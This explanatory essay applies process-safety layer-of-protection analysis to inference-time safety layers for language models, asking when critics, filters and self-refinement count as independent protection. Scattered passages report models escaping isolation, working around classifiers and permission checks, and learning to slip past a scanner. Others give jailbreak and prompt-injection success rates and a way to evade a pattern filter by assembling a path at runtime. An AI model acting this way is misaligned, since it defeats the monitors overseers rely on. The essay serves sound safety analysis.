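# When inference-time safety layers count as independent protection for language models

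## Layer-of-protection analysis and the safety layers around a language model

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for estimating how often a given accident will happen at a plant that has several safeguards against it. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1990s and still use it. An analyst multiplies the frequency of the failure that would start the accident by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. Most of the method is rules about which safeguards to count, because including one that duplicates another, or that fails along with the equipment it monitors, makes the estimated accident frequency too low.

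Firms that deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, also use several safeguards at once. They train the model to behave well and add checks that run each time someone uses it. The model may review and rewrite its own answer, a second model may criticise the answer, or a filter may block it. These checks are called inference-time safety layers, and they don't change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The model they surround is the base model, and the layers together form a stack. An engineer who adds a third layer to a stack would like to know how much risk it removes. Chemical engineers have argued about the same question for tanks and reactors for thirty years.

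### Where the method came from

*LOPA* (Dowell and Bridges, 2018) dates the method to the mid-1990s, when Art Dowell introduced it at the chemical maker Rohm and Haas and William Bridges introduced it at ARCO Chemical and the firm JBF Associates. Standards committees were then drafting rules for safety instrumented systems, the automatic trips that shut a process down when a sensor reads out of range. Some drafts would have required a trip of a set reliability for a given consequence, with little regard for the plant's other safeguards. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that some of the originators needed a way to show that their existing safeguards were adequate. LOPA therefore began as a way to claim credit for existing safeguards, though engineers now often encounter it as a list of reasons to refuse that credit.

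Several companies presented their versions of the method in October 1997 at a conference of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The attendees agreed that the method needed a book. A committee with Dowell and Bridges as principal authors published it in 2001 as *Layer of Protection Analysis: Simplified Process Risk Assessment*. The British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003), the British printing of an international standard on safety instrumented systems, devoted an annex to LOPA. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes the standard, kept the annex in the second edition, IEC (2016).

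Bridges and Dowell, who had expected far fewer, think engineers have probably performed several million LOPAs since. The originators intended the method for perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of the scenarios that a hazard review identifies, mainly those that confuse the review team, and they wanted only an order-of-magnitude answer. LOPA uses fixed rules instead of the detailed modelling that a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident) would require.

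### The calculation

LOPA analyses one scenario at a time, where a scenario pairs one cause with one harmful consequence. In the steps that CCPS lists, the analyst first identifies a consequence serious enough to justify the analysis, then selects a scenario that leads to it. The analyst identifies the initiating event (the failure or action that starts the scenario) and estimates how often it occurs, usually per year. The analyst then lists the safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers (IPLs) and assigns each a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails to act when needed. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the PFDs gives the expected frequency of the harm. If that frequency exceeds what the company has decided to tolerate, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

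For a scenario with two qualifying layers the formula is

f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂

where f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event and f the frequency of the harmful consequence. This is a simplified form of a rule that holds for any two layers:

f = f₀ × P(layer 1 fails, given the initiating event) × P(layer 2 fails, given the initiating event and the failure of layer 1)

LOPA replaces each of these conditional probabilities with a single figure from a handbook or a test record. This is sound only if layer 2 fails no more often after layer 1 has failed, and if neither layer fails more often because of the initiating event. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) states the same two requirements and recommends fault trees where dependencies are too large to ignore. Bridges and colleagues say that an analyst cannot use LOPA at all without independence.

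How much protection two layers give together depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each has a PFD of 0.1. If they fail independently, both fail in 1 per cent of demands. If the second fails half the time when the first has failed, both fail in 5 per cent. If they always fail together, both fail in 10 per cent, and the second layer adds no protection. Each layer on its own fails in 10 per cent of demands in all three cases, so an engineer who tests the layers separately cannot tell which case applies.

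The risk reduction that an analyst may claim for a layer is its credit. A PFD of 0.1 earns a credit of a factor of 10, and a PFD of 0.01 a factor of 100. Because the figures are powers of ten, the multiplication amounts to adding up zeros, and Bridges and colleagues wonder why anybody buys software for a sum like 1+1+2=4. The training slides *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, from the consultancy Kenexis, give these usual values:

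| Safeguard | PFD | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | 0.1 | 10 |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 0.1 | 10 |
| Spring-loaded relief valve in clean service | 0.01 | 100 |
| Automatic shutdown, by grade | 0.1 to 0.001 | 10 to 1,000 |

A layer's PFD has to cover everything the layer needs in order to work. Relief valves are the standard example. In data that companies pooled for a later guideline book, the valves themselves had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02. But maintenance crews can shut off a relief valve with a block valve in the same pipe, and the chance that somebody had left the block valve closed, despite a tag meant to prevent it, was 0.01 to 0.04 in the same data. The book therefore sets the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1, a tenfold reduction in risk, until a site proves that it does better.

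### An overfilled vessel

*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) works through an example involving a vessel of flammable liquid. If the vessel fills completely, the pressure can burst it, and the released liquid can ignite and kill someone on the site. The company in the example tolerates this event once in a million years.

The accident can start in two ways. The control loop that keeps the liquid at the right level (a sensor, a controller and a valve) can fail dangerously, at an assumed rate of 0.1 per year. The operator can also make a mistake when filling the vessel by hand at start-up. With two fills a year and a one-in-ten chance of error, the rate is 0.2 per year. The vessel is protected by a high-level alarm, a second control loop that vents excess pressure, and a relief valve. The calculation also includes the chance that someone is nearby.

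| Initiating event | Per year | Alarm | Venting loop | Relief valve | Person nearby | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level loop fails | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Operator error at start-up | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00002 |

A 1 in the table means no credit. The alarm takes its signal from the level loop, so it gets no credit when that loop has failed. The venting loop gets no credit in the same row because it runs on the same control system. The same alarm gets a factor of 10 when the cause is the operator's mistake.

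The two rows add up to 0.00012 per year, 120 times the tolerable figure. To close the gap, the company needs an automatic high-pressure shutdown with a PFD of 0.0083 or better. If the analyst had wrongly credited the alarm in the first row as well, the calculated PFD requirement would have been 0.033, and the company could have bought a shutdown system four times as likely to fail.

Even the credit in the second row can be challenged. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a 2018 note from the consultancy Primatech, gives no credit when the initiating event is an operator's error and the safeguard relies on the same operator to correct it. If the person who overfilled the vessel also answers the alarm, the figure in the second row rises tenfold and the shutdown system needs a PFD of about 0.0033.

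Beedle, however, tells the story to warn that strict rules can exaggerate risk. On a complex with 200 control loops, a failure rate of 0.1 per year for each loop would mean a dangerous failure every two or three weeks, and Beedle doubts that this matches what operators see. The standard values are deliberately pessimistic conventions, so a LOPA result based on them is pessimistic too.

### What qualifies as an independent protection layer

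The 2003 standard sets four tests for a protection layer. Specificity requires that engineers designed the layer to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event, such as a runaway reaction or a fire, though that event may have several causes. Independence requires that the layer does not rely on the other layers. Dependability requires that the layer does what its designers intended, and that its design accounts for both random breakdowns and systematic faults, which are errors built into the design or the procedures. Auditability requires that people can check regularly that the protection still works.

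The standard also requires an IPL to cut the risk at least a hundredfold and be available at least 90 per cent of the time. The slides *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* require only a tenfold cut, which matches the 0.1 probability of failure on demand that practitioners assign to many safeguards.

The 2003 annex's wording on independence is incomplete because it mentions only the other protection layers. CCPS defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario "independent of the initiating event or the action of any other layer of protection". People tend to check whether safeguards depend on one another and overlook the initiating event, which happens before any safeguard is needed and may already have disabled some of them. For example, a pump that runs on mains power cannot protect against a power cut. The same problem can affect people. The 2003 standard's table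 lists a PFD of 0.01 or lower for a trained person who is not under stress, and 0.5 to 1 for a person under stress. If the emergency itself causes the stress, the initiating event has removed most of the protection.

Nobody can therefore certify a safeguard as an IPL once and for all. Primatech notes that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another, as with the vessel's alarm. When one cause can make several layers fail together, known as common-cause failure, the note allows credit for only one of them.

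CCPS later expanded the criteria into seven core attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Independence and auditability carry over from the older list. Dependability is split into integrity, which is the risk reduction that a layer can reasonably achieve given its design and upkeep, and reliability, which is the probability that it keeps working to specification over a stated period. Functionality covers most of what specificity did and is stricter, because the layer has to act in time, under real operating conditions, in every mode in which the hazard can arise, and even when other layers have failed. Access security and management of change are new. Access security addresses people altering a safeguard without permission, and management of change addresses people altering it with permission but without reviewing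 the effect. Both problems also occur when software teams change live systems.

Practitioners do get these tests wrong. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* draws on more than fifteen years of LOPA work and reports that analysts and the people who install and run the layers are often confused about the attributes. In 2005 an overfilled petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England led to explosions and a five-day fire that engulfed 20 storage tanks. Britain's safety regulator later reviewed some early LOPA studies of overfill protection. The failings it found included double counting of human checks, no consideration of common-cause failures, and data that the sites' own experience did not support.

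The guidance that followed, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, states a requirement that the list of attributes only implies. A complete layer needs the means to detect the danger, determine what to do, and act effectively in time. A separate level sensor with its own alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also needs a person or device to respond to the alarm and a valve or pump to stop the flow.

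### Three kinds of layer for a language model

The same division into detecting, deciding and acting works for software, and it separates designs that product descriptions tend to lump together as "guardrails".

In self-refinement, the base model first writes a draft. The program that runs the model then sends back the draft and the original request, with an instruction to look for faults, perhaps against a written policy. The model writes a criticism and then a new version. Some designs merge these two steps, and others repeat the cycle a set number of times or until the model reports no further faults. The base model does all the detecting and deciding. It also does most of the acting, because the program only passes along the latest version, so a harmful draft is replaced only if the model writes something better.

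A critic wrapper uses a separate model call to check the base model's proposed output or action before it takes effect. Code intercepts the proposal and sends it to the critic in a new prompt, together with a policy. The critic may be a different developer's model, a smaller model from the same family as the base model, or the base model itself under another prompt. It returns text that amounts to allow, block or try again, and ordinary code reads and carries out this verdict.

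The designer also chooses how much the critic reads. A critic that sees only a proposed command cannot tell whether the user asked for it, while one that sees the whole conversation is also exposed to any passage that misled the base model. The code also needs a rule for when the critic times out or returns unreadable output. If the rule lets the action through, each such failure counts towards the layer's PFD, much as the closed block valve counts towards the relief valve's.

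An output filter releases or blocks what the base model has produced. Usually, a trained classifier scores how likely the response is to be harmful, sometimes using the request as well. A threshold turns the score into a label, and code acts on the label. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes most existing guardrails, including Llama Guard 3, as working roughly this way, assigning a safety label to the finished text of a response. Llama Guard 3 is itself a language model that Meta trained for classification, so a filter and a critic can be more alike internally than their names suggest. *ProbGuard* proposes a filter that works while the response is still being generated. It uses the probabilities the base model assigns to possible words to estimate the chance that the rest of the response will be unsafe. Its training targets are estimates of how likely an unsafe continuation is, made by sampling many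 continuations of a response.

The simplest kind of filter is a rule layer, a set of hand-written patterns with no learned component. A rule might reject every command that deletes files outside a temporary folder. It does not take the reason for a deletion into account, so it will block some legitimate work. It will also miss any harm its author did not foresee, but no argument in the conversation can change what it blocks.

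Probability of failure on demand (PFD) has to be reinterpreted for these safety layers. A stuck relief valve fails against every surge of pressure until somebody repairs it. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold normally gives the same text the same label every time, so it consistently misses some texts and catches others. Its PFD is the share of harmful cases it misses, which depends on which harmful cases arrive as much as on the classifier.

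### One request through all three

Suppose an administrator asks a coding agent to free some space on a nearly full server. The base model looks through the folder names and proposes a command to delete "old_exports", which holds the only copy of last year's customer records. In LOPA's terms, the proposal is the initiating event, and the permanent loss of the records is the consequence.

The first layer is self-refinement, in which the program returns the command to the base model and prompts it to check whether the command could do any damage. The model may detect that the folder's contents were never inspected and replace the deletion with a command that lists the files. Or it may again classify a folder with "old" in its name as safe to remove, and the command goes forward unchanged.

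The wrapper now holds the command back and sends it to the critic along with the administrator's request. This critic cannot open the folder, so it can judge the command only from the request for disk space and the fact that the command would free some. A less cautious critic allows the command, while a more cautious one returns it with a comment that the agent should inspect the folder's contents first, and the base model tries again.

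The last layer is a filter that compares the path in the command with a list of protected folders. If the administrator put the exports folder on the list months ago, the filter blocks the deletion, regardless of what the two earlier layers output. If the folder is not on the list, the filter lets the command through and the server deletes the records.

Suppose the agent makes ten proposals of this sort a year and each of the three layers, tested separately, misses one in ten. Multiplying the three miss rates gives an expected 0.01 losses a year, or one every hundred years. But the misleading folder name that caused the proposal may also lead the model's review and the critic to let it pass. If those two layers stop none of these proposals, only the filter reduces the risk, and the expected rate is one loss a year.

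*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for stacking such layers, which is that their miss rates multiply if they fail independently. It also notes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". To apply LOPA to self-refinement, critic wrappers and output filters, an analyst has to decide which of their miss rates may be multiplied in, and what value to use for each.

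## The case for crediting every layer that works

One view is that every layer that works should get credit. No safeguard for a language model is reliable enough to use alone, so developers should stack several imperfect ones, and every layer that catches something lowers the risk. On this view, a critic that catches nine in ten harmful commands counts as a tenfold reduction in risk, and so does a filter with the same catch rate.

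Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, have often looked for one extremely dependable technique. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) doubt that any single technique can be dependable enough when the possible harm is a catastrophe. They favour defence in depth, the practice in nuclear power and other hazardous industries of using several protections so that the system stays safe if some fail. Experience with filters supports this doubt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on blocking jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), acknowledges that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find new ways past defences that used to work.

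### What the developers claim

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles. OpenAI doesn't expect any single intervention to solve safety, so it layers defences such that all of them would have to fail for an incident to occur. It adds that each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps", which is the closest the statement comes to a claim about correlation. If the gaps were literally unique, no attack would get through, because the next layer would stop any attack that found the gap in one. OpenAI claims only that stacking reduces the odds of a failure or an attack slipping through.

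OpenAI's later documents take the same position. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment as the primary lever against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer of protection. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies defence in depth to a model's whole life, from research to public release.

Anthropic has described a planned system of four layers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The layers include access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, and other classifiers that monitor afterwards. Each layer is meant to catch misuse that got past the earlier ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models had, it said the first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect.

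Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team working on the safety of very capable AI, asked in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) how the company can limit the harm if alignment, as the first line of defence, fails. The company's plan treats its AI agents as possible rogue insiders, and Google DeepMind's *How we’re securing internal systems against increasingly capable and imperfectly aligned AI* (2026) presents the plan as defence in depth that goes beyond alignment.

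In these statements, the companies claim that layers help, not that the layers fail independently. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an older, stricter definition of defence in depth as multiple safety measures "with uncorrelated failure modes", and warns that such measures may be hard to find. Anyone who applies that definition to the companies' statements will attribute to the companies a claim they have not made.

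OpenAI's procedure for approving a model resembles LOPA until the last step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff identify how a severe harm could occur and which safeguards address each pathway. For every safeguard, they choose a measure of its efficacy and a threshold it must reach. A LOPA analyst would then multiply the layers' failure probabilities, but OpenAI passes the evidence to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that if the remaining risk is too high, the company will not deploy the model without further mitigations. A committee can allow for layers that fail together, but only by judgement.

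One detail of the *Preparedness Framework* comes close to what LOPA requires. One claim that could justify a release is that monitors can still stop a user in time if the model does not refuse a harmful request. This claim is about how the monitors perform once the model has failed. The suggested tests are weaker than the claim. They include simulated attacks on each monitoring mechanism to measure its detection rate, but that rate measures performance after the model fails only if the testers use requests the model failed to refuse.

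Google DeepMind (2025) also relies on judgement. A governance body reviews a safety case, an assessable argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such documents an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten

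The argument for giving full credit to every layer comes from multiplication. Dung and Mai start with a single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time. They compare it with ten techniques that are each ten times less reliable, so that each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, the chance of harm is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. Ten mediocre safeguards would then be a hundred million times safer than one good one. No developer knows how to build a single safeguard that reliable, which is why the arithmetic is so attractive.

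Dung and Mai then suppose that the failures are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one technique fails, they all do. The chance of harm is now 0.1, because nine of the ten techniques add nothing, and the stack is ten times worse than the single technique it replaced. The two results differ by a factor of a billion. Miss correlation, written φ, measures where a pair of layers falls between these two cases. It is 0 when their misses are uncorrelated and 1 when they always occur together.

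Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss invalidates the first result. Suppose one harmful case in a thousand defeats all ten safeguards, perhaps because it uses a disguise that none of them recognises. The stack then fails at least once in a thousand cases, ten million times as often as we would expect from multiplying the individual failure rates. Adding an eleventh safeguard that also misses those cases would not bring the failure rate below one in a thousand.

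### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Whether real techniques share blind spots is the question Dung and Mai set out to answer, and they knew of no earlier work devoted to it. They took seven ways of making a model safe:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has another model do the rating, guided by written rules.
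- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the supervision of a less capable one.
- Debate has two models argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

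They checked each technique against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Developers may be unwilling to bear the technique's cost. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Several models may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may produce bad behaviour across many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may be little easier than producing one. A model may generalise dangerously from its training to new situations. In the table, × marks a failure mode that applies and ? an unclear case.

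| Technique | Cost | Capability | Faking | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| RLAIF | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
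| Iterated amplification | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

The top three rows are nearly identical, and they cover the cheap techniques that fit how companies already train models. A developer who adds RLAIF and weak-to-strong training to RLHF covers none of RLHF's five failure modes. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because they share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, though Dung and Mai leave open whether debate works in practice. They tentatively conclude that many failure modes are common to many techniques, and that the risk of an AI catastrophe may therefore be much higher than it seems.

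These marks are based on argument, and the paper describes the exercise as exploratory. Its discussion is also more critical than the table in places, counting extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI and acknowledging that iterated amplification could suffer from both deception and collusion.

Two techniques that share a failure mode do not always fail together, but it is unsafe to estimate how often both fail by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose a troublesome condition holds in 10 per cent of cases, and each technique fails 55 per cent of the time when it holds and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. Each then fails in 10 per cent of cases overall. Even if their failures are independent both when the condition holds and when it does not, both techniques fail in 3.25 per cent of cases, more than three times the 1 per cent that multiplying the overall rates gives.

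Dung and Mai infer that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails in familiar ways. A simple calculation supports this. If an existing layer misses 10 per cent of harmful cases, adding a second layer that also misses 10 per cent, but catches only a fifth of the cases the first missed, lowers the joint miss rate to 8 per cent. Adding instead a layer that misses 30 per cent, independently of the first, lowers it to 3 per cent.

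All this concerns training and design. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm from an imperfectly aligned model. Critics and output filters belong to this omitted group, which Dung and Mai call promising additions to a stack because the methods work so differently. That hope is reasonable for a rule layer with a list of protected folders, which doesn't need to judge answers and can't collude with the model. It is less obviously reasonable for a critic, which is itself a language model judging another model's work.

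### What a correlated layer still adds

Defenders of stacking point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. Correlation between the layers' failures reduces this benefit, but eliminates it only if the second layer misses everything the first misses, which is unlikely when the two are built differently. OpenAI's modest claim about reducing the odds therefore holds even if the failures are correlated.

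One layer has sometimes caught what another missed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that when the isolation around a research model failed, OpenAI's monitors detected the model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. In a system card covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions.

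The reply depends on the assumption that the extra layer can only block outputs. On a fixed set of cases, a filter that only blocks can't increase the number of harmful outputs that get through. Self-refinement could increase it, because the model may replace a harmless draft with a harmful one.

It also assumes the cases stay the same once the layer is added. In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI describes a model that deliberately got round a scanner, and warns that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards around defence in depth, with monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

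Sometimes one layer protects better than two. Anthropic used to run separate classifiers on users' messages and its model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, one weakness of this system was that attackers could split a harmful exchange so that the answer looked harmless without the question. For example, an answer about food flavourings is harmless unless the user has set up "food flavourings" as code for chemical reagents. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer in the context of the question.

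Layers also have drawbacks, and one that catches very little may not be worth the legitimate work it blocks. The earlier generation of these classifiers added 23 per cent to the computing power needed and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* says limited its use. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that reduced how often biology questions caused the system to switch to a less capable model by about 85 per cent.

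### Worth having and worth a factor of 10

Whether a layer is worth having is a separate question from whether an analyst may multiply in its failure probability. A layer is worth having if it stops enough of the harm that would otherwise get through to justify using it. To multiply in a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, an analyst needs to know that the layer misses no more than a tenth of the cases that get past the base model and every earlier layer.

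The monitoring of Mythos 5.1 meets the first standard. Its catches show that the monitor can stop things the classifiers let through. But we can't use them to calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because nobody knows how many workarounds got past both the classifiers and the monitor.

An analyst could easily slip from one claim to the other when using GPT-6 Astra's results. OpenAI tested the model against indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and it resisted 99.79 per cent of them. Suppose a firm adds a filter that missed one injection in ten in its own trials. The analyst might multiply 0.21 per cent by 0.1 and conclude that attackers would succeed 0.021 per cent of the time. But the filter matters only for the injections that would succeed against Astra, and those may be the best disguised, so its record on ordinary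 injections gives little idea of how many of them it would catch.

Suppose a critic misses 100 of 1,000 harmful commands. A filter misses one in ten when tested separately, but it stops only 50 of the 100 that the critic missed, so it halves the number that get through. An analyst who credits the filter with a factor of 10 will predict that 10 commands get through, and one who gives it no credit will predict 100, when the actual number is 50. The usual LOPA convention gives no credit to a safeguard that cuts risk less than tenfold, and supporters of stacking can fairly object that this ignores real protection. The correct factor is 2, which the analyst can find only by running the filter on the commands the critic missed.

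The firm can install the filter without settling any of this, because halving the harm is a gain even if the firm documented a larger reduction. But if it relies on the assumed factor of 10 to drop a human reviewer or to give the agent access to live customer records, it will be taking five times the risk it approved.

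## The case for crediting only layers that do not depend on the base model

A stricter position applies LOPA's rules to language models unchanged. An analyst may credit a layer only if it would still work after the base model has gone wrong and does not rely on another layer that already has credit. A layer that fails either test gets a failure probability of 1 in the calculation, like the vessel's alarm after the level loop had failed. The firm can keep the layer but can't use it to justify giving an agent more access or dropping a human reviewer.

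Chemical plants also have a general-purpose device that can both run the process and check it. Engineers have argued for decades about how much protection they may credit to it.

### Two loops in one controller

The basic process control system is the computer that keeps a plant's temperatures, pressures and levels normal. It is not a safety system, and its makers don't have to build it to the standard for one. But it is already connected to sensors and valves all over the plant, so engineers often program protective functions into it and then want credit for them.

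IEC 61511, the international standard on safety instrumented systems, allows some credit for protective functions in the control system. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis, explains the limits in a 2025 company podcast. Each function can be credited with reducing risk by at most a factor of 10. At most two items in a scenario may run through the control system, including the initiating event if it is a failure of that system, so an analyst may credit two protective functions, or only one if a failed control loop started the scenario. Marszal, who helped to develop the standard, recalls that the committee thought a limit of one item "too restrictive".

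Marszal's example is a furnace that heats a liquid as it flows through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, spilling the liquid into the firebox. The control system can turn the burners down to a minimum flame when the flow drops, and it can sound an alarm when the tubes get too hot, so that an operator steps in. If a broken pump stopped the flow, the analyst may credit both, for a combined factor of 100. If the flow control loop itself failed, the analyst may credit only one, probably the alarm, because the burner response uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

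The two functions also have to be separate enough to deserve the credit. The standard leaves that to judgement, and Marszal's rule of thumb is that they may share the central processor and nothing else. Bridges and colleagues are stricter and want separate sensors, input cards, processor cards, output cards and valves, so that the functions share only the backplane, the board that the cards plug into. *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs*, a trade article from The Petro Solutions that draws on CCPS's LOPA book, defaults to the strictest approach, in which one failed loop disqualifies every other loop that uses the same logic solver, the part that decides when to act.

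Bridges and colleagues have also seen organisations get round the rule by documenting one shutdown system as two. The system has two sensors and two valves but only one logic solver. Documenting it as two systems lowers the calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD), although both depend on the same logic solver. A software team could make the same mistake by prompting one critic model twice, once about data loss and once about security, and listing the two prompts as two layers.

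Marszal's more generous rule works because the processor is rarely the part that fails. According to *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*, the logic solver fails at least a hundred times less often than the sensors and valves, so it is still working in 99 out of 100 loop failures. The effect on the total follows from a risk equation in Alijagic (2025), in *Optimal SIL Allocation to the Safety Functions Implemented over Layers of Protection*. If two layers guard against the same harm, its simplest form is

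P(both fail) = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₁ × P₂

where P_c is the probability that the shared component fails, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the layers' own parts fail. However good those parts are, the total cannot fall below P_c.

Suppose each loop fails in 10 per cent of demands, including 0.1 per cent caused by the shared processor. Both loops then fail in 1.08 per cent of demands, which is a risk reduction factor of 93, close enough to 100 for an order-of-magnitude method. A third loop on the same processor would raise the factor to only about 500, not 1,000. Marszal's fault trees show the same pattern, in which two loops that share only a processor can reach a factor of 100, but the processor keeps the system from reaching 1,000.

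Self-refinement has no such dependable shared part. The base model produces the proposal, the review and the revision, and a mistaken judgement by that same model often starts the scenario. The reason for relaxing the rule in a plant therefore does not apply here, even if the rule itself seems to allow one more item.

A spare copy of the model doesn't count as independent protection. Under a note in the standard, a hot backup controller, which waits to take over from the main one, is not treated as independent. The two controllers share firmware and a switching mechanism, and the backup takes over only if the system detects that the main controller has failed. A second copy of a language model can take over when the first one times out, but a confident wrong answer does not trigger the switch.

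### Sensor, decision-maker and final element

Training slides from Purdue University divide a safety instrumented system into sensors, logic solvers and final elements, which are the valves or other devices that act on the process. Dowell's *Understanding IPL Boundaries* describes how each part can fail to do its job without breaking. A closed valve in the pipe leading to a sensor keeps the sensor from detecting a problem. A bypass switch in the wrong position keeps the logic solver from triggering a response. An open bypass pipe lets gas flow around a safety valve that has closed correctly.

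For a language model, the sensor reads the request or the output, the decision-maker judges it, and the final element blocks or replaces it.

| Layer | Sensor | Decision-maker | Final element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | Base model | Base model | Base model |
| Critic wrapper, base model as critic | Base model, with a new prompt | Base model | Code |
| Critic wrapper, another model as critic | Other model | Other model | Code |
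| Output filter | Classifier or pattern, reading the base model's text | Classifier's threshold, or the pattern | Code |

Self-refinement shares all three parts with the base model, and under LOPA's rules sharing any one of them would disqualify it. According to the Process Improvement Institute, the consultancy where Bridges is technical director, a control loop and a shutdown system must not share even a valve. If the valve sticks open, scale jams it, or somebody leaves it under manual control, neither system can close it. Self-refinement has a similar weakness at the last step, because the model may correctly identify a dangerous command and still write a replacement that does the same damage.

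The two versions of the plant rule give different results only for a critic wrapper that uses the base model as its critic. Ordinary code carries out the verdict, and the critic gets its own prompt, which may leave out the conversation that misled the model the first time. An analyst following Marszal could argue that this resembles a second loop on a shared processor and give it a factor of 10. An analyst following Bridges and colleagues would give it nothing, because they require separate processors too. Their version fits language models better, because Marszal's argument requires the shared part to fail rarely, and the base model does not meet that requirement.

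Using a different model as the critic separates all three parts from the base model only if the critic blocks the action. If it sends the command back for another attempt, the base model has to write the safer version and is again the final element.

Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, tested a design in which a separate detector examines each request first, but the base model often still makes the final decision. If the detector labels the request unsafe, code returns a refusal without sending the request to the model. Otherwise, the code puts a short risk report in front of the request and sends both to the model, which decides how to respond.

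One of the two detectors is a small guard model that labels a request safe, unsafe or controversial in a single pass. The other is an agent that can gather evidence over several steps, using tools such as a search for known jailbreak phrases, before it writes its report.

How much this helped depended heavily on the attack. One attack disguises a harmful request and gets the model to reconstruct it. On requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, this attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against the unprotected reasoning model Qwen3-Thinking. The guard model cut this to 67 per cent, and the agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, cut it to 1 per cent. Another attack lures the model into a harmful story over several turns, and the agent reduced its success rate only from 100 to 54 per cent.

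These figures combine the requests that the detector blocked with those that the model refused after reading the detector's report. Only the blocking is independent of the model, so a strict analyst would credit the detector with just the attacks it blocks. The report might even make the detector and the model fail together, because if the detector wrongly labels a request safe, the model reads that label just before the request and could become more willing to comply.

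An output filter comes closest to being independent of the base model. A separate classifier can score the output, and code can block the response if the score crosses a threshold. But the classifier reads text that the base model wrote. Marszal describes a similar problem with two flow sensors that have separate connections to the same pipe. The same fluid runs past both, so both connections can clog at once. Likewise, a base model that writes in an unusual form can defeat a filter that shares none of its components. For instance, it could write a script that deletes the "old_exports" folder but assembles the folder's name only when it runs, and a filter that searches the text for that name would find nothing.

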